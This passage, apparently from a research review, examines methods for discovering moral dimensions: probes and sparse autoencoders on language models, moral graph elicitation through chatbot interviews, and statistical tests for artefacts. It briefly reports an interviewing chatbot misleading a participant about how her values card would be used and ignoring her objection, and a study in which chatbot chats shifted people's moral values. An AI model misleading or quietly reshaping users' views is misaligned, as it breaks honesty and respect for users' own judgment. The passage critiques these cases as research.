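A probe trained to recognise care can classify every sentence correctly by checking whether the second number is positive and ignoring the setting. K-means with two clusters looks for the grouping that minimises the average squared distance between each sentence and the centre of its cluster. That distance is 1 if the sentences are grouped by setting and 100 if they are grouped by foundation, so k-means groups them by setting. Each cluster then contains as many care sentences as fairness sentences, so knowing a sentence's cluster doesn't help predict its foundation.

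A real model's activity consists of thousands of numbers, and much of it reflects a text's subject and style. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 moral prompts and recorded which of its neurons, or single units, stood out, along with a description of each neuron written by another AI system. Only about 5% of the descriptions concerned ethics, and some of the most prominent groups of neurons were named after the scenario's setting. In prompts about a runaway trolley, however, ethics neurons were about four times as common among the ten most active as in the full lists of recorded neurons. The study didn't alter any neurons to test their effect on the answers, and Dasdan and colleagues stress that a small share of neurons may still have a large effect.

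A successful probe doesn't show whether the model also represents moral considerations that nobody has tested for. If the table in the example had a third number, 1 when the person affected has consented and −1 when they have not, the care probe would remain perfect and k-means would still group by setting, so neither result would reveal the third number. A probe trained on consent would detect it, but only someone who already suspected that consent was missing from the taxonomy would train one.

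### What the foundations leave over in a dilemma

One result at first seems to show that the taxonomy leaves something out. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. If the model represented such dilemmas simply as care plus authority, the direction for care-authority dilemmas would lie in the plane spanned by the care and authority directions.

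About 12% of the direction lay in the plane spanned by the two relevant foundations, measured as the squared length of its projection at the best layer. The figure was 4% for planes spanned by two foundations not involved in the dilemma, so the relevant foundations do contribute. Using all six foundations instead of the relevant two raised the average across layers only from 9% to 11%, which leaves roughly nine tenths of the direction outside the space the foundations span.

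Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, such as the trade-off between two demands. Reblitz-Richardson also considers that it may reflect style, since the dilemmas are short narratives while the sentences behind the foundation directions are plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that the foundations could express, the dilemmas grouped with the foundations they involve.

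The comparison with the psychologists' vignettes suggests that a large remainder is normal when the sentences change, even if no moral consideration has been added, so its size is weak evidence of a new one. Directions for the same foundation had a cosine similarity of at most 0.21. The square of 0.21 is about 0.04, so more than 95% of one direction's squared length lay outside the other, although both were supposed to represent the same moral concern.

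### Whether unlabelled features recur

Sparse autoencoders are a more promising way to look for a missing dimension, because training one requires no moral labels and can produce many thousands of features. One feature might respond to refusals of consent, even if the taxonomy doesn't mention consent. But a feature that appears in one training run and not in the next is hard to treat as a discovery about the model.

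In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how far features recur when the amount of training data changes. They trained autoencoders on the activity of three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (short pieces of text), and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired every feature with one in the reference. Each feature has two directions, one that determines when it becomes active and one that it contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity. They counted a feature as recovered if both directions matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table gives the results for two common autoencoder designs on the model Gemma-2-2B.

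| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK design | Recovered, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even with 50 million training tokens, more than half of the features had no close match in the reference. Yet the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Good performance therefore doesn't show that two autoencoders have found the same features.

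A looser standard of matching that relies on pairing alone can count different features as the same. With 5 million tokens and the BatchTopK design, both directions gave the same partner for 67% of features, but the partners were often not very similar. In one such pair from the ReLU design, the smaller run's feature responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

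Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, so their figures don't show how often features recur when researchers repeat a run with the same amount. Other studies they review tested this by changing only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the runs learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information and lie in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data fix the plane that contains care and fairness but not the axes within it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that features will converge with more data if, among other conditions, there is a single best set of features to find. The impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement is a reason not to assume that one exists.

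The problem was less severe in Movva and colleagues' autoencoder for preference data, which had only 32 features and learned similar ones in a second run. None of the recurrence figures are specific to moral features, which may be more or less stable than features for code or comparative adjectives.

A search for missing dimensions would also have to start differently from the studies of moral foundations. In the hospital example, researchers could give a model cases A and B, which score the same on harm and fairness, and list the features that differ between them. The list should include features that track refusal, along with many that only track differences in wording. Researchers could then steer the model with each feature and see whether its verdict changes.

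Researchers shouldn't restrict the list to features that sound moral. Dasdan and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to competition in both sport and strategy may become active for a moral dilemma about cooperation, whatever the dilemma's moral content. Similarly, a feature for signatures and paperwork might distinguish a patient who agreed from one who refused.

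## Structured interviews: asking people to state and compare their values

Researchers who find a feature that affects people's judgments still have to guess what it means to those people, unless they ask them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a method called moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case and turns each person's answers into a short description of a value. Other participants then compare these descriptions. The participants describe their own values, whereas the readers in the Axies study named the values in other people's opinions.

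### From a slogan to a values card

The method takes a narrow definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Values are criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

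The chatbot, GPT-4 with special instructions, asks people what they pay attention to when they choose. If someone answers with a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story from the person's own life or about someone they admire. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. In a talk about the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) explains that the list is the important part. Three people who all say they value honesty may get different cards because one attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how listeners might misunderstand, and the third to whether the words feel true.

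Before the participant sees a card, software checks whether an earlier participant's card means the same thing. If so, the participant sees the earlier card instead and says how well it fits.

### From cards to a graph

GPT-4 next looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other. For each pair, it writes a story about someone who used to choose by the first card and now chooses by the second. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. If most say yes and few think the opposite, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

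Here is an invented example, in which a patient refuses an operation that would save their life:

| Card | What it attends to |
|---|---|
| Preserving life | the chance of recovery |
| Informed choice | the chance of recovery, and whether the patient understands it |
| Understanding the refusal | both of these, and what the patient fears and hopes for |

Forty people read about a nurse who moves from the first card to the second, and 30 say she became wiser. Only 12 read about a move from the second card to the third, and 9 of them say the same. The rest are mostly unsure, so both pairs get an arrow. Nobody compares the first card with the third.

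If the researchers counted votes, "informed choice" would win by 30 to 9. Instead they use PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages. Imagine a reader who wanders from card to card. At each step, the reader follows an arrow with a probability of 85% (a common setting) and otherwise jumps to a card at random. From a card with no outgoing arrow, the reader always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. If random jumps give every card a share *b*, the scores are

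preserving life = *b*,

informed choice = *b* + 0.85*b* = 1.85*b*,

understanding the refusal = *b* + 0.85 × 1.85*b* ≈ 2.57*b*.

The scores must add up to 1, so they are about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, and the third card wins.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design before the trial, defends this way of passing votes on. If Alice considers Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty considers Carla's wiser than hers, Alice's vote can count for Carla's value too, because Alice trusts Betty's judgment. But Alice has endorsed only Betty's value, and she might reject Carla's if she saw it.

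### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

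In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed each participant their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers treat this as evidence that people endorsed the wiser card over their own, but participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own card.

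Participants also seemed to agree on the comparisons. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, reports that 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and that the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Sometimes Republicans and Democrats favoured different cards but both judged a third wiser.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because participants judged what an adviser should attend to, and people who disagree about abortion can agree that an adviser should listen. GPT-4 had also picked the pairs and written each story to make the change look like progress. The researchers could have measured the stories' effect by giving some participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

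### Whether the interviews found anything new

None of these figures shows that the interviews uncovered a consideration missing from earlier lists. Klingefjord and colleagues did not compare their 85 cards with Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) or the Schwartz values. The cards they print mostly look like more specific versions of familiar values. "Religious Adherence" fits under Schwartz's tradition, and "Informed Autonomy" fits under self-direction.

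Participants also saw a mixture of cards written for all three questions and chose those they thought wise to apply to their own. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards contain little that is specific to abortion or homework. The software had also selected cards similar to the participant's own, which would tend to bring the two figures closer together.

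An interview can still find things that other methods can't. In the hospital example, a participant could bring up consent even if the researchers had never thought of it. Participants can also say whether a criterion matters to them for its own sake. The raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred prose to lists, and an interviewer could have asked whether they preferred it only because it was easier to read.

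Most importantly, participants can object if a values card misrepresents them, whereas Movva and colleagues' raters had no chance to do so for the features that described them.

### An objection that changed nothing

The paper includes the full transcript of one interview. The participant begins by saying that abortion is murder and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. The chatbot asks how her faith has guided her own decisions, and she describes a time when she thought she was pregnant. The chatbot then offers her the card "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

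She objects that this is right only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replies that the card concerns only how ChatGPT treats her. This is misleading, because the researchers were collecting values to guide a model that everyone would use. She accepts the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanks her but does not change the card.

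Her objection is useful because it shows that the card misstates her view, but the card stayed as it was. The card also omits her first concern, that abortion kills a being who can suffer. Even a short fixed list of values would have covered that concern under harm, so an interview can lose a consideration that such a list would include.

### Who chooses the words

The language model that interviews people also writes the cards, so the cards may state values that people didn't express. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* presents the model's wording as an advantage because it helps people with different ideologies accept the same card, but such wording can also hide their disagreements.

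Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants can edit their cards, and that 95% felt well represented by the merged version. They also argue that a value described this way is hard to fake, because people know what to attend to only if they have lived by it. People whose first answers sounded ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else. The researchers take this as evidence that the chatbot did not pressure them to change their views, but people who readily accept a flattering description of themselves would give the same survey answers. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may affect the stories, and suggest replacing the stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations.

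Talking to a chatbot may also change what people think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated the acts again after discussing them with a chatbot, and once more at a later follow-up. Discussing a verdict may influence people more than answering questions about what they attend to, so the result doesn't apply directly to structured interviews. Still, an interview may partly shape the card that someone endorses at the end of it.

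A commenter on Klingefjord and colleagues' announcement, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, asked whether changing the process would change the results. The researchers tested only one version of their interview, so they can't say. Interviewing similar groups with different language models would be a good first test.

Researchers could also repeat the interviews later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) suggests a design in which participants chose, over up to ten sessions, which of two patients should receive a kidney, and some dilemmas were repeated with the patients' positions swapped. If people endorsed quite different cards for the same case a month later, their first endorsement would be weak evidence of a lasting value.

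### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser", a term critics might call too vague to vote on. A person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. This may be because A makes clear what was important about B, or because it balances B with other concerns.

The researchers rely on the stories to convey this meaning, and admit that participants may have understood it differently. The definition also concerns a change in how one chooses, while participants judged a change in how a fictional person chooses. Some may have voted for the card they liked better.

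The definition creates another problem for finding missing dimensions. In the parenting case, participants judged "igniting curiosity" wiser than "inspiring discipline" because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which are different goods. Missing dimensions are often separate in this way too. Considering consent doesn't remove the need to consider harm, so a card about consent alone should get no arrow from a card about harm. The arrows can show which descriptions people find more complete, but researchers would have to look for a new dimension among the cards.

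### How rare insights can get lost

Arrows require broad agreement, so a majority could block an insight that only a few people understand. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that PageRank can raise the rank of a value that few people hold. For example, they found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As they added comparisons from more participants, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they counted direct votes.

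This is encouraging, but it is only one value in one case, and the researchers chose it because it was the most common in this group. An insight that only one participant had would be a harder test.

The method could miss such an insight at several points. In the invented example, if only 5 of the 12 readers had considered "understanding the refusal" wiser, it would have received no arrow and tied for last place with "preserving life". A card that resembles no other may never reach a vote, because GPT-4 must first find a plausible card to pair it with. The software may also merge an unusual card with a more common one. Researchers looking for missing dimensions should therefore also read the low-ranked and unconnected cards.

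The Meaning Alignment Institute also warns against using this method for conflicts in which one side must lose, especially where a majority could use it against a minority. The method assumes that people can find a value that both sides consider wiser, and when they can't, the graph gives no recommendation.

### Thick models of value

The moral graph's creators later joined a larger group to defend the general approach. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions need "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to each other. They contrast these models with two common approaches.

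The first approach is to record people's preferences, but these don't show the reasons behind a choice. Putting career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Researchers also can't ask about every possible choice, so they need some idea of what values are before they can pick informative questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, they have to know to ask about conflicts between truth and kindness.

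The second approach is to write values down as free text. Suppose a model has been told to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. The instruction doesn't specify which of these is helpful, or how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty. Free text also allows slogans and statements like "The AI should be fun", which give little guidance.

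Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure:

- limit what values can be about or what form they take, as the values cards do
- tie them to real practice, for example by counting something as a norm only if a community accepts it
- test whether they remain useful across many people and situations, as honesty does
- require each new value to improve on an earlier one, as the moral graph does

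The complaint about free text is fair, but it partly applies to the cards too, because a model still has to interpret the phrases they list, such as "signs of genuine curiosity". Edelman and colleagues also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell people's own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. Their warning is about free text, but it applies equally to a card that a chatbot drafts at the end of an interview.

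An interview format designed to filter out slogans can also exclude real moral considerations, such as duties. A nurse may believe that a competent patient's refusal is binding even when respecting it does the patient no good. The chatbot would treat this belief as a rule and ask what good the rule protects, and the card might list the patient's sense of control instead of the duty. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that some rules have no underlying value, and that in those cases the chatbot tends to find something else the person cares about.

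### Later work

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They leave open whether moral graph elicitation works for larger and more diverse populations. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues did not know whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph. Klingefjord's project *Wise AI* raised $5,550 towards fine-tuning an open model, and its page lists the grant as complete.

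*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) instead had people play a role-playing game, and a language model inferred their views on privacy from what they wrote about it. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the model's predictions. They also tested versions of the model without the anthropological material meant to help it interpret the players, to see whether that material improved the predictions.

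Ten questions is a small test, but the moral graph study has no comparable check. Researchers could add one by asking participants about new cases and seeing whether people's own cards predict their answers better than cards picked at random. If they don't, participants may feel well represented by cards that have little to do with how they judge.

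## How to test whether a discovered dimension is an artefact

Researchers can be satisfied with a factor or cluster that isn't real, just as participants can be satisfied with an inaccurate values card. Artefacts can arise when researchers choose participants and cases, when participants answer, when software analyses the answers, or when someone names the result. Each stage needs its own test, because a test that detects one kind of artefact usually misses the others.

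### Participants and cases

The choice of cases can create a pattern that doesn't exist more widely. Suppose refusal and severe harm are unrelated among all operations, but researchers study only operations that led to a complaint. If one of these operations did little harm, the patient most likely complained because they had not agreed to it. Refusal is therefore associated with low harm in this sample, and an analysis could produce a dimension running from "injury" to "overridden wishes". Researchers can check for this artefact by writing cases that combine every level of harm with both consent and refusal.

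Cases written to fit a taxonomy cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a consideration that the taxonomy leaves out. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote and graded 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. When models chose among all six, they mostly picked care and fairness. A model that gave most weight to consent could have shown it only by picking whichever action happened to respect consent. Someone who doesn't know the taxonomy would have to collect new dilemmas, since testing more models on the same ones wouldn't help.

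### Habits of answering

Some people agree with almost any statement. If agreement always counts as moral concern, these people score high on everything, and factor analysis finds a general factor of "moral concern". The usual test is to reverse half of the statements. People who value obedience should agree that children must obey and disagree that children may ignore their parents, so the two answers should correlate negatively. A habit of agreeing pushes the correlation in the positive direction.

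People also endorse what sounds good. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, and one component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 of the questions for six properties, including how much inner experience a "yes" implies and how socially desirable it is. Models at one end of the component agreed more with questions about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. The six properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences in how questions related to the component, so neither "inner experience" nor "desirability" is an adequate name for it.

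A dimension that appears in only one answer format may also be an artefact of that format. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity when it had several options, but accepted it fairly often when it was the only one offered. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used both simple statements and short scenarios to ask about the same 12 tendencies, such as refusing harmless requests. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

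### How large a factor noise can produce

Even when answers are unbiased, unrelated questions correlate slightly by chance, and factor analysis turns these correlations into factors. An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than a single question does (an eigenvalue above 1).

Suppose 200 people answer 20 unrelated questions. With *p* questions and *n* people, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise is about

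(1 + √(*p*/*n*))² = (1 + √(20/200))² ≈ 1.73.

The random variation around this value has a scale of only about 0.06, according to a formula in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017), so the largest eigenvalue is almost certain to exceed 1. The 20 eigenvalues average exactly 1, and typically nine or ten of them are above it, so the old rule would give nine or ten factors where there are none.

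Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with one based on the data. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes the most widely used version:

1. Put the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question.
2. Shuffle each column separately. This keeps the spread of answers to each question but breaks the links between questions.
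3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat with new shuffles.
4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. Compare the second factor with the second-largest eigenvalues, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

An eigenvalue that is large enough to rule out chance in one study may be too small in another. In Iyer and colleagues' liberty questionnaire, the second component had an eigenvalue of 1.48. With 11 statements and 3,732 people, noise would reach only about 1.11, so chance doesn't explain this component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a second eigenvalue of 1.49 for AI models' scores on six benchmarks. Because the sample was small, the threshold from shuffled data was 1.92, so this component didn't exceed what chance could produce.

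A factor that passes parallel analysis is unlikely to come from chance, but it may still come from the method. In a very large sample the noise threshold falls close to 1, and a few similarly worded questions can produce a factor above it. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), a guide to measurement in software engineering, describes a large dataset in which parallel analysis kept 21 factors, the old rule kept five and theory predicted six. Contreras rejected the parallel analysis result for the 25 language models because it included 19 small factors that seemed to come from the method.

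### Searching through many candidates

A sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of features to test. If researchers test 1,000 features that have no effect on judgments, and count any result with *p* < 0.05 as a discovery, they should expect about 50 false discoveries.

If 20 of the 1,000 do matter and the test detects 80% of those, researchers get 16 real finds and 49 false ones. They can then test all 65 on new judgments, where about 13 real finds and two or three false ones should pass. Agrawal and colleagues used preregistered experiments to do this for the Moral Machine. Another option is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs *p* < 0.00005, which makes even one false find unlikely but also misses many weak real effects.

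Researchers should also compare the share of variation that clusters explain with the share the same algorithm explains on data without clusters. If texts are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and k-means cuts the line in half, the average squared distance to the nearest centre falls from 1/12 to 1/48. The two clusters explain 75% of the variation, although the texts form no groups.

For a model's internals, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on networks with random weights. (The title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish.) If *B* random networks are available and *m* of them score at least as well as the real one, then

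*p* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *B*).

One way to test a probe for consent is to compare how well it works on the real network and on random networks. If none of 99 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 0.01. If the probe works equally well on random networks, it is probably detecting words such as "refused", and its performance is not evidence of what the model learned.

Repeating the analysis with another random seed can show whether a dimension depends on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in an autoencoder with 131,000 features recurred across seeds. Researchers should also repeat the study with other participants and other models. They can compare the loadings from two samples with the congruence coefficient, which is the cosine similarity between the two lists of loadings.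 A value of 0.95 or more usually means that two factors are practically the same. Contreras kept five factors, and all of them passed this test when one half of the runs was compared with the other. But both halves came from the same models answering the same questions, so any bias in the questions would appear in both.

### Whether the name fits

A name can make a group of statements seem to belong together when they don't. An intruder test checks for this by asking raters to pick the odd one out from five statements, four from the group and one from elsewhere. A guess is right 20% of the time, so a rater who guessed in all 20 rounds would get at least ten right only about 0.3% of the time. But if the group is named "consent", raters may spot the intruder just because the other four statements mention hospitals, so a group can pass the test even when its name is wrong.

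Blind naming tests whether a dimension has the right name. People who haven't seen the taxonomy read the statements and propose names. Other people receive only one of the names and use it to predict which new cases belong to the group. The name "consent" should predict this better than rivals such as "medical setting", especially for refusals that have nothing to do with medicine.

A language model used to name groups of statements may produce the labels "care" or "authority" whatever the statements have in common, because its training data includes a great deal about Moral Foundations Theory (MFT). Researchers can test for this by giving the model random groups of statements. If it labels these with foundations just as readily, its labels for the real groups are weak evidence of what those statements share.

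Using several models helps only partly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) had several models label survey questions with the Schwartz values and used the majority label. This removes mistakes that only one model makes but keeps any that most of them share. Contreras found a hint of shared bias when comparing how responsive the 25 models were. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only at 0.18 with human ratings, although the sample is too small to be conclusive.

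### Whether it means the same in every group

A dimension can also depend on how people in one country read the questions, in which case the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance. Researchers usually test for invariance with this model of a person's answer to question *i*:

*xᵢ* = *τᵢ* + *λᵢη* + *εᵢ*.

Here *η* is the person's position on the dimension, *λᵢ* is the loading, *τᵢ* is the expected answer of someone at *η* = 0, and *εᵢ* is whatever the dimension doesn't explain. Researchers fit the model to several groups, first letting the loadings differ between groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the fit becomes clearly worse, the question relates to the dimension differently across groups. Comparing group averages requires equal *τᵢ* as well as equal loadings, which are called metric invariance.

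For example, a statement might read "doctors should ask for permission" in one language and "doctors should beg for permission" in another. Fewer people will agree with the second version, even if both countries care equally about consent. The loadings could be identical, but *τᵢ* would differ, so a comparison of averages would show an apparent cultural difference caused by the translation.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models need the same check. Without invariance, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all.

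### Human questionnaires given to language models

Many studies skip this check. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave four models the second MFT questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times per language, and averaged the answers for each foundation. Repetition makes the averages more stable, but an average for "authority" means little unless the model's answers to the six authority statements reflect something in common.

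Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, examined the factor structure of answers to personality questions. They compared 365 people with about 400 runs of each of three GPT models. The expected six traits fitted the human answers only moderately. For GPT-3.5 the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1, for GPT-4 it found no solution, and a newer GPT-4 gave some questions the same answer every time, which ruled out any factor analysis. The invariance test requires the structure to fit each group first, so they couldn't run it. All three models are long outdated.

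More recent evidence for Schwartz's value categories is mixed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests on eight open models. In the first, the models answered a questionnaire for the Schwartz values. The value that a question was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% when the researchers shuffled the value labels. The second test measured how likely the models were to write various replies to real user questions, using replies that earlier research had linked to values. There, the values explained no more than shuffled labels did. Human ratings of the same replies showed some structure (8.4% against 2.3%), so the replies themselves can't fully explain the models' result.

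The likely reason is that the wording of the questions reveals what they measure. One personality item describes "a forgiving nature", and a model can recognise the trait and answer accordingly. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide such clues, the share explained fell from 49% to 24% for personality and, less clearly, from 53% to 43% for values. Models may also have seen the questionnaires in training and repeat what they memorised, a problem that Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call data contamination.

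Some studies do find the human structure of values in models' output. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers told models which values to hold, and every tested model's answers formed Schwartz's circle. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews evidence that human personality factors fit models' answers poorly, but it also describes a method that largely recovered the circle from free text.

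These results needn't conflict, because the researchers correlated different things. Peereboom and colleagues compared runs of one model, Plisiecki and colleagues compared 50 different models, and *Teaching Values to Machines* compares simulated people. A model may well have learned that people who value tradition rarely value stimulation, and use this when it simulates a person, even if its own behaviour has no such pattern.

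A questionnaire with a clean structure also may not predict anything. Contreras found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour. The study used new questions written about how assistants behave, so human categories don't explain the low correlation.

Using models in place of human participants can create a false discovery about people. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a scenario from an earlier study of people's judgments, in which a doctor either reports fraudulent billing or keeps silent. The models broadly reproduced people's judgments of the doctor's character. But all five rated the doctor's wish to help others 0.65 to 3.52 points higher on a six-point scale when the doctor reported the fraud, while people's ratings didn't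 change. A researcher who surveyed only the models would have found a link between whistleblowing and altruism that the human participants didn't make.

### New cases and controlled changes

A dimension can pass all of these tests and still duplicate what the taxonomy already covers. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that "rationality", one of its five factors for language models, correlates below 0.5 with each of the ten Schwartz values, and treats this as a difference between models and humans. But the ten values together may predict rationality much better than any one does. If the values were uncorrelated with each other, they would explain 42% of its variation, the sum of the squared correlations. They do correlate, so the actual figure could be higher or lower, and measurement error accounts for part of the unexplained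 variation.

In a stricter test, researchers add the new dimension to the best model that uses only the old categories and their combinations, then check whether predictions improve on cases that neither model has seen. They should set aside whole cases, not just some of the ratings for each case, because otherwise the new scores may improve predictions only by helping the model recognise particular cases.

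Researchers also need an experiment that changes only whether the patient consents, because better predictions can't separate consent from anything correlated with it, such as age. Each participant should read only one version, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. A separate group should rate the harm in both versions, in case refusal makes the operation seem more harmful. A third version could change an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the operation, to check whether editing the text shifts judgments by itself.

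### Testing the discovery of consent

Suppose an analysis of judgments about the hospital cases finds a dimension that someone names "consent". The table lists ways this finding could be false.

| What produced the apparent dimension | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Researchers used only cases that led to complaints | Cases that combine harm and consent in every way |
| Participants agreed with every statement about patients' rights | Statements with reversed wording |
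| Unrelated answers correlated by chance | Parallel analysis |
| It was the luckiest of 1,000 features | New judgments, or a stricter threshold |
| One training run happened to produce it | Other seeds |
| The statements share a hospital setting | Blind naming, with refusals outside medicine |
| A translation changed how people read a question | A test of measurement invariance |
| Refusal made the operation seem more harmful | Separate ratings of harm |
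| Patients who agreed were also older | An experiment that changes only the patient's answer |

The statistical checks are worth running first because they need no new participants, but the experiment provides the strongest evidence. In the original example, approval was 80% for case A and 20% for case B. If researchers change only the patient's answer and approval falls just to 75%, some other difference between the cases caused most of the gap.

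### Real dimensions that fail the tests

A consideration that matters only to a minority can disappear in an average. Suppose approval falls by 50 points among the 10% of people who care about consent and stays the same among everyone else. Average approval then falls by only 5 points, and researchers need nearly 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. If approval also rose by 50 points among another 10%, the average wouldn't change, and a larger sample wouldn't help. Researchers can find such groups by giving each person many cases and estimating individual weights, as Over and Greenberg did. But searching for subgroups adds more tests, so researchers have to confirm any groups they find in a new sample.

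Parallel analysis can miss small factors and factors that affect only a few questions. Suppose a 20-question survey includes two questions on consent, which correlate at 0.3 with each other and don't correlate with any other question. The underlying eigenvalue is 1.3, which parallel analysis can't reliably distinguish from noise in a sample of 200. A direct test of the correlation between the two questions would easily detect it.

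A strong factor can also hide a weaker one, a problem that Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. If a general tendency to condemn accounts for half the variation in each of the 20 questions, noise in the remaining half could produce eigenvalues only up to about 0.87. But shuffling keeps each question's full variation, so the second-largest shuffled eigenvalue is still about 1.5, and a real second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.4 fails the test. Dobriban and Owen suggest subtracting the strong factor first and searching what is left. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists this sensitivity to strong factors as a weakness of existing versions of the test.

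A strict comparison between seeds has a similar weakness. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports recurring subspaces behind unstable features. Before rejecting a feature that doesn't recur, researchers should check whether a group of features recurs together.

Two groups can share a moral concern even when a dimension fails an invariance test between them. People in one country may think the patient must agree to an operation, while people in another think the family must. Statements about the patient's signature would then have different loadings in the two countries, although people in both object to doctors who operate without permission. An experiment could mislead in the same way if researchers asked only about the patient's agreement, so they would have to vary who refuses before concluding that consent doesn't matter in the second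 country.

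## What discovered dimensions show about value pluralism

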